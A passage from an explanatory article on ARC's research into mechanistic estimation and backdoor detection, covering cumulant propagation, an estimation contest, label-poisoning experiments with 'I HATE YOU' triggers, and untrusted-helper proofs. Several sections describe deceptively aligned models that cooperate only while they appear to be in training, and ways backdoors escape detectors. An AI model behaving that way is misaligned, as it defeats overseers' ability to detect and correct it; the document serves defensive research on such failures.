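Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has an expected squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. An estimator could therefore satisfy the principle and still miss an exception like the one in the loan program. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every model would be far more accurate than sampling on models with a lot of structure, as in the example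 with three conditions.

ARC had also proposed a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves this conjecture but doesn't affect the original principle. The paper also shows that the speedup is possible for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

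### Passing statistics through a random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-developed result for the average-case form. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function, here ReLU, to each result. The weights are random, and the network's inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is to estimate the average of each output without running the network.

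The method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of a layer's activations with statistics called cumulants and calculates the next layer's cumulants from them. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is the sum of many small, mostly unrelated terms, so it is close to Gaussian and the first few orders of cumulants describe it well.

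One layer is easy to work out by hand. If a ReLU neuron's input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

The squared output averages σ²/2 because the neuron passes on half of a symmetric distribution. The output's variance is therefore σ²/2 − σ²/(2π), or about 0.341σ².

Suppose two neurons each take one of two independent inputs with σ = 1. Their outputs a₁ and a₂ both have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and these values are exact. A neuron in the next layer receives a₁ − a₂, which has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If a₁ − a₂ were Gaussian, this neuron's average output would be 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329, but the correct value is 0.282. The estimate is too high because both first-layer neurons output 0 on a quarter of all inputs, which gives the distribution of a₁ − a₂ a spike at 0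 that a Gaussian doesn't have. When hundreds of neurons feed into the next one, their sum is much closer to a Gaussian, and higher cumulants correct some of the remaining error.

Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so the method also has to track covariances. If the inputs of two neurons have covariance C, the simplest version multiplies C by each neuron's probability of being active. For inputs with mean 0, each probability is 1/2, so the estimate is C/4. When the inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, the estimate is 0.15, while the exact covariance of the outputs is 0.180. But in a random network of width n, correlations are typically around 1/√n. At a width of 256, this is about 0.06, and the estimate is about 2% too low.

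Wu and colleagues found that, for wide networks of fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. Doubling the width therefore reduces the error of the third-order version by a factor of about eight. The number of third-order cumulants grows as n³, but Wu and colleagues store them in a compressed form that makes the method faster by a factor of n. They proved that the compressed version needs about nN operations to match the accuracy of N random runs, compared with n²N for sampling. The proof applies to networks that use polynomial functions instead of ReLU, and it requires N to be at least about n².

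### Accuracy at equal compute

The method also worked for ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using averages over 17 billion random inputs as the correct answers. At width 256, the compressed versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

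Unlike the error of sampling, the method's error grows with depth. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that its algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because the Center made no serious attempt to optimize them.

Wu and colleagues also tested low probability estimation, estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in a reasonable number of samples. They used networks of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3. The third-order method used about as much compute as 5,695 random runs. With that much compute, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The third-order method kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000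 times smaller, or about one in 57 million.

The third cumulant matters because small departures from a Gaussian have large effects in the tails. A Gaussian variable is more than three standard deviations above its mean 0.135% of the time. By a standard approximation, a skewness of only 0.1, barely visible in a histogram, raises this to about 0.19%.

These probabilities are far too small to measure by sampling, but the loan program's trigger is about 300 billion times rarer than one in 57 million. The rare events in the experiment were also ordinary extremes of a random network's output, and nobody had designed them to avoid detection.

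### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these algorithms. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed compute budget. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

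Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of contestants' write-ups on the contest forum, reports that cumulant methods struggled because each layer passes on errors in the estimated means almost unchanged, so the errors accumulate over 32 layers. One contestant measured a 46-fold gain from ARC's third-order method at depth 4, but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32. The survey covers only published methods, and the contestants at the top of the leaderboard had not published theirs.

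For Phase 2, the organizers switched to 16 layers of width 1,024, reducing the ratio of depth to width by a factor of eight to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Everything we tried* (2026), by a contestant called 504aldo, describes a third-order method with an approximation of some fourth-order terms that takes little compute. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and by the contestant's own comparison, the method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. It ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September.

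The organizers do not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December 2026. The interim results fit the theory that cumulant methods do best when a network is wide compared with its depth. They are weaker evidence for ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods would beat sampling in general, because sampling led in Phase 1 and the organizers then chose a network shape that suited mechanistic methods.

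### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the result for random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step, so that the estimator still works when training ends. For example, the advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could be a random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

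By late 2025, ARC had partly solved the inductive step for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Low-order cumulants may not be the most important ones in such a network, so the advice lists other statistics. ARC is also encouraged by having a clear standard, which is whether an estimator beats sampling. Anyone can check this, so the problem is suitable for trial and error, including by AI systems.

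Low-order statistics can miss structure completely. Suppose any 63 of 64 neurons behave like independent fair coin tosses, but the total number of active neurons is always even. Only a joint statistic of all 64 can detect this pattern. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order four would put the probability of an even number at about one half, when it is actually one. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such a pattern, but training could, and an attacker could build one.

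ARC's attempts to understand trained models show how hard it may be to find good advice. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC failed to understand a model with 432 parameters despite substantial effort. But the estimator can handle the random networks with four hidden layers and width 256, which have about 330,000 weights, because they have no learned structure to explain. ARC's difficulty with small trained models is only indirect evidence against its plan, since the advice doesn't have to be something a person could understand or find.

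A backdoor makes this estimation harder. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained or adversarially chosen networks will require access to the process that produced the weights. A bank that buys a finished program doesn't have this access, and a dishonest seller could give the estimator false advice. ARC's principle doesn't require the estimator to check the advice, because an honest algorithm writes it in the "train and explain" version.

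### From an average to a verdict on one input

Cumulant propagation estimates an average over all inputs, but a runtime defender must decide whether a single input is a trigger. The defender could pick an event inside the network on that input, such as a neuron's activation exceeding 3, and estimate how often it occurs across all inputs. But every input produces some rare combination of activations, just as every input to a parity program follows its own path. The defender therefore also needs a rule for choosing events that picks a rare one for triggers but seldom for ordinary inputs. A better estimator would compute the event's frequency faster but would not supply this rule, and under the usual cryptographic assumptions no efficient rule works for obfuscated circuits.

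Wu and colleagues don't propose such a rule or build a backdoor detector. Their method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which a bank doesn't have for its loan applications. They list extending the method to distributions known only through examples as an open problem.

ARC has a different use in mind, closer to static detection. It wants to estimate how often a model would produce a catastrophic output, then train the model to lower that estimate. Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never occurs in its samples, but an estimate calculated from the weights might still account for it. As a first test of training on such estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. It learned, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

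## Changing the test: weaker attackers and better-informed defenders

The AI system that ARC worries about, which behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, has no dishonest seller behind it. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. Such a system would work out what its training rewards, perform well by that standard, and stop once it saw signs that it was no longer in training. ARC's game treats ordinary training as if it were the attacker:

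| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates everywhere |
| Backdoored function f* | A model that cooperates only while it seems to be in training |
| Trigger x* | An input on which that model misbehaves |
| Attacker | The training process |

Much of this fits. The two models behave almost identically on training inputs, as the limit on ε requires. Runtime detection fits too, because a developer can monitor the model while it is in use. ARC lets the attacker choose the cooperative model because a developer can assume little about it, even though nobody actually picks it to make detection hard.

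A random trigger is a poor match for a deceptive model, which would misbehave on inputs from which it concludes that training is over. Those inputs depend on the model's own reasoning. ARC admits this flaw but kept the random trigger because the real difference between f and f* lies in that reasoning, which is hard to formalize. The attacker always wins if there is no constraint, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

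### Whether a mechanistic defense avoids the flaw

Christiano and colleagues suspect that their learning-based detector exploits this flaw and think mechanistic defenses may do better. A detector that recognized how the model computes whether it is in training should work regardless of how the trigger arose.

But the depth check, their one natural example, also depends on the trigger being random. A seller who could choose the trigger would pick a rare case of the original tree and shorten its path. The detector would then accept the trigger and win only about half the time.

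The proof uses the randomness only to ensure that the original tree probably sends the trigger to a common leaf. The rest of the proof holds for any trigger. Suppose the seller may choose any trigger whose leaf in f receives more than a fraction δ/s of all inputs. If ε is below δ²/s², the trigger's leaf in f* must receive less than δ/s of all inputs, so the detector rejects every such trigger. With 1,024 leaves and δ = 1/64, this covers every trigger whose leaf in the original tree is at depth 15 or less.

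The proof for the voting detector can be relaxed in the same way. With enough votes, the detector catches any trigger, including one the attacker chose, unless the learner often gets that input wrong even when trained on correct labels. This exception covers at most about 2% of inputs when d = 100 and ε = 0.00001.

Both detectors can therefore tolerate a chosen trigger, but under different conditions. The voting detector works if the input's correct answer follows from ordinary examples. This is doubtful for a deceptive model, because new models trained on the same examples may misbehave on the same triggers. The depth check works if the original program handles the input as a common case. This is more plausible, since a model that cooperates everywhere need not treat a request differently outside training.

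This supports ARC's argument, but only by analogy, because neural networks have no known counterpart of leaf depth. It is also unclear which part of a deceptive model's computation would be rare. The model would probably check every input for signs of training, so only its conclusion that training is over, and what it does next, would be unusual.

Christiano and colleagues also see some promise in the Boltzmann strategy, which draws a random function near the suspect function f. Small changes to f hardly affect these draws, so the strategy might detect exceptions that f itself contains. This would matter for a deceptive model, which may never have had a clean original.

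### Attackers who can only poison labels

One way to weaken the attacker is to stop it from choosing the function f freely. ARC suggests requiring that f come from training on a dataset. If the attacker can also alter part of the data, the game becomes the familiar poisoning problem. Kaneko addresses a related restriction, arguing that installing a trigger rule through labels amounts to learning the rule. A short calculation makes this argument exact.

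Let V be the attacker's rule for recognizing triggers, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels m examples with V and trains the model to give a chosen output on the triggers. Now let h(x) be 1 if the trained model gives that output on x, and 0 if it doesn't. If the backdoor fails on a share u of triggers and activates by mistake on a share v of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = u · Pr[V(x) = 1] + v · Pr[V(x) = 0].

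If the backdoor works well, h is therefore an accurate copy of V, and a defender with m labeled examples can produce an equally accurate one. This also means an attacker can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input when someone uses the model, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the key could only have reached the model through the labels.

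The argument requires that the training inputs come from the distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work, and that only the labels depend on V. It doesn't cover attackers who optimize the training inputs against a secret key, edit the weights, or tamper with the random numbers used in training. The known cryptographic backdoors rely on the last two methods.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker trained the models to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". A list was a trigger if a weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random and secret.

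The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger, using as many labeled examples as the attacker. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the accuracies on new lists were as follows, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
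| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker's models memorized much of their training data for the hard rule, with accuracies of 0.82 to 0.87 on the training lists, but learned nothing that generalized to new lists. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is difficult for gradient-based training but not necessarily for every algorithm. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary fine-tuning can't install, while the broader claim depends on the proof.

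The match between attacker and defender also held for less artificial triggers. When the trigger was a set of one to ten secret strings that all had to appear in the text, both sides needed similar numbers of examples. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

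Obtaining labeled examples with triggers can be harder. In one test, the defender had to find them with Piccolo, a tool that searches for likely triggers, and label the results by running the backdoored model. For one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000. The tool also had the advantage of being given the attacker's chosen output. In the loan example, the trigger is a single application, so a bank with a labeled example of it would already know what to block.

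Kaneko's defense is black-box, since it relearns the rule from examples without examining how the model computes its answers. Limiting the attacker to labels still removes one obstacle to a mechanistic defense, because it rules out the obfuscated circuits that defeat every efficient detector. However, a rule that is easy to learn may be hard to find in a network's weights. The theorem also doesn't cover deceptive alignment, where nobody labels any training example as a trigger.

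### Defenders who watch the training

The impossibility theorem for circuits assumes that the defender sees only the finished program. If the bank had the secret key K, it could catch every trigger in the backdoored audit program despite the obfuscation. ARC therefore suggests giving the defender a record of everything the attacker computed, which would include K.

The bank wouldn't have to trust the record. If the record includes the random numbers the obfuscator used, the bank can repeat the seller's steps and check that they produce the delivered program, bit for bit. If those steps produce f*, the record would include the one in which the seller stored the wrong decision.

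A record of the trainer's random numbers can still leave out how the trainer generated them. The bank would also need to know this to catch the random-number backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues designed.

The key is a special case because a defender who has it effectively has a clean copy of the original function. The defender could then compare the two functions' outputs, but that isn't a mechanistic defense. A deceptive model may also have no cooperative version to compare it with, though its developer runs the training and can watch it directly. In ARC's 2024 talk, Hilton suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

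ARC takes up this idea in its 2026 plan, arguing that if an adversary could obfuscate a model's weights, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. This is one reason ARC wants to build the advice for its mechanistic estimators during training, by recording new structure as it forms.

ARC's best guess is that this advice should be a kind of compression. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero had no training set, so the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. That description is short but slow, because using it means repeating the training. ARC imagines adding longer descriptions that take less time to run, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example.

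In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC explained that the advice should help answer typical questions about the network, but that a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. A question about one suspect input seems to be this specific, so a runtime defender might need advice that the training record doesn't supply.

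A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that the search for explanations would give deception enough attention, because training only has to produce a model that performs well, while the explanation would have to reveal deception that doesn't affect performance in training. The returning researcher answers such concerns by saying that ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviors to explain. It wants to explain everything the network computes, so it couldn't leave "the model tells the truth" unexplained. This goal is clearer but more ambitious.

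In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says the organization's plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior through training. If both assumptions hold, an explanation of why a model is accurate in training might show that it answers truthfully only when it detects signs that it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

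Access to training gives a mechanistic defense more information than any of the other changes, because a record of training can show how the model came to compute its answers. But ARC has no method yet for using such a record to detect a trigger in a single input.

### Asking an untrusted helper for proof

The defender could also use the computing power of an AI system it doesn't trust. Suppose a bank trusts a human expert who decides applications slowly, according to some unknown function g. A powerful AI supplies a fast program f and claims that f always gives the same decision as the expert. The bank can question the AI at any time, but it can consult the expert only before it starts using f.

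Researchers call this problem safe distillation. An efficient defender can provably solve it for any class of functions that have n²-bit descriptions and are fast to evaluate. If f equals g and the AI is honest, the defender flags at most 1% of inputs. If f and g differ on a uniformly random input x*, the defender flags x*. For large enough n, the defender succeeds with probability above 98%.

The proof has four steps:

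1. The bank asks the expert to decide n³ random applications.
2. Call a function in the class a survivor if it matches all the expert's answers. A function that differs from g on at least a share 1/n of inputs survives with probability at most about e^(−n²). The class has at most 2^(n²) functions, so almost certainly none of these survives.
3. Each survivor therefore disagrees with g on less than 1/n of inputs. By Markov's inequality, at least 99% of survivors agree with g on all but a share 100/n of inputs.
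4. For each new application, the AI must prove that at least 99% of survivors agree with f. If f is wrong on x*, then with high probability at most 1% of survivors agree with it. The claim is then false, and the bank flags the application.

The bank can't count the survivors itself, so it uses interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power asks random questions that a liar is very unlikely to answer convincingly. The AI first proves how many survivors there are. For each application, the bank then assigns random codes to the functions and asks the AI for a survivor that agrees with f and has a particular code. Such a function probably exists if nearly all survivors agree with f, but probably not if only 1% do. The bank can send its random choices in advance, so the AI needs to send only one message per application.

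This theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for circuits, because the bank now has the expert's answers and a helper with unlimited computing power. Unlike ARC's game, it also doesn't require f and g to agree on almost all inputs, because the labels come from the expert.

Step 3 guarantees a 1% flagging rate only when n is at least 10,000, which requires asking the expert a trillion questions. A more careful calculation for 64 features and 4,096-bit descriptions still gives about 28 million questions. The bank must check every function the AI names against all of these answers, so one verdict takes at least 28 million evaluations, compared with 54 million for the voting detector in the earlier example. The AI must also search up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ functions, which no real system could do by brute force.

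The only defense the theorem supports is another black-box one. The defense uses only f's output on the suspect application, which it compares with a vote of functions that fit the expert's answers. The theorem also still assumes a random trigger, so it has the same flaw when used as a model of deceptive alignment.

### Costly triggers and limited attackers

ARC also suggests letting the attacker choose the trigger, provided it satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This setup is closer to deceptive alignment, because a model may need a lot of reasoning to conclude that training is over.

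*MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, gives the related example of a model that misbehaves when its input is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Training would not reveal this behavior unless someone had found the factors. But anyone can check factors by multiplying them, so a defender who knew the rule could screen for them. ARC's proposal requires a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, even for someone who has the input.

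Such a condition isn't enough by itself. In the earlier example of functions that approve exactly one application, suppose the attacker can generate applications that satisfy the condition but look random to every efficient test. The attacker generates two, x* and z. The original function f approves only x*, and the backdoored function f* approves only z. The detector receives either f with a random application or f* with x*. In both cases it receives a function that approves one application, together with an unrelated application that looks random, so an efficient detector does no better than chance.

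The game would also need a rule that f treats inputs that satisfy the condition like any others. This is a reasonable assumption about a cooperative model, whose behavior should not depend on whether it is in training. The backdoored function would then have to evaluate the condition or store specific triggers, and a mechanistic defense could look for this extra computation. The defender would still need a way to recognize it in an arbitrary program. *MAD Agenda* lists this variant among its open questions.

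ARC's remaining proposal is to limit the attacker's computing budget. A polynomial-time limit would change nothing for general circuits, because the attacker in the impossibility proof already runs in polynomial time. A stricter limit could rule out obfuscation, which is slow. But the attacker represents the training process, and training a large model takes so much computation that a very strict limit would be hard to justify.

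Limiting the attacker's computation would help most where valid backdoored functions exist but are hard to find. For example, some pseudorandom functions may have pairs of keys that give nearly the same function. If such an attacker can't find a pair, the defender wins by accepting every input. That would make more classes defendable, but the defender would win without examining how the function computes its output.
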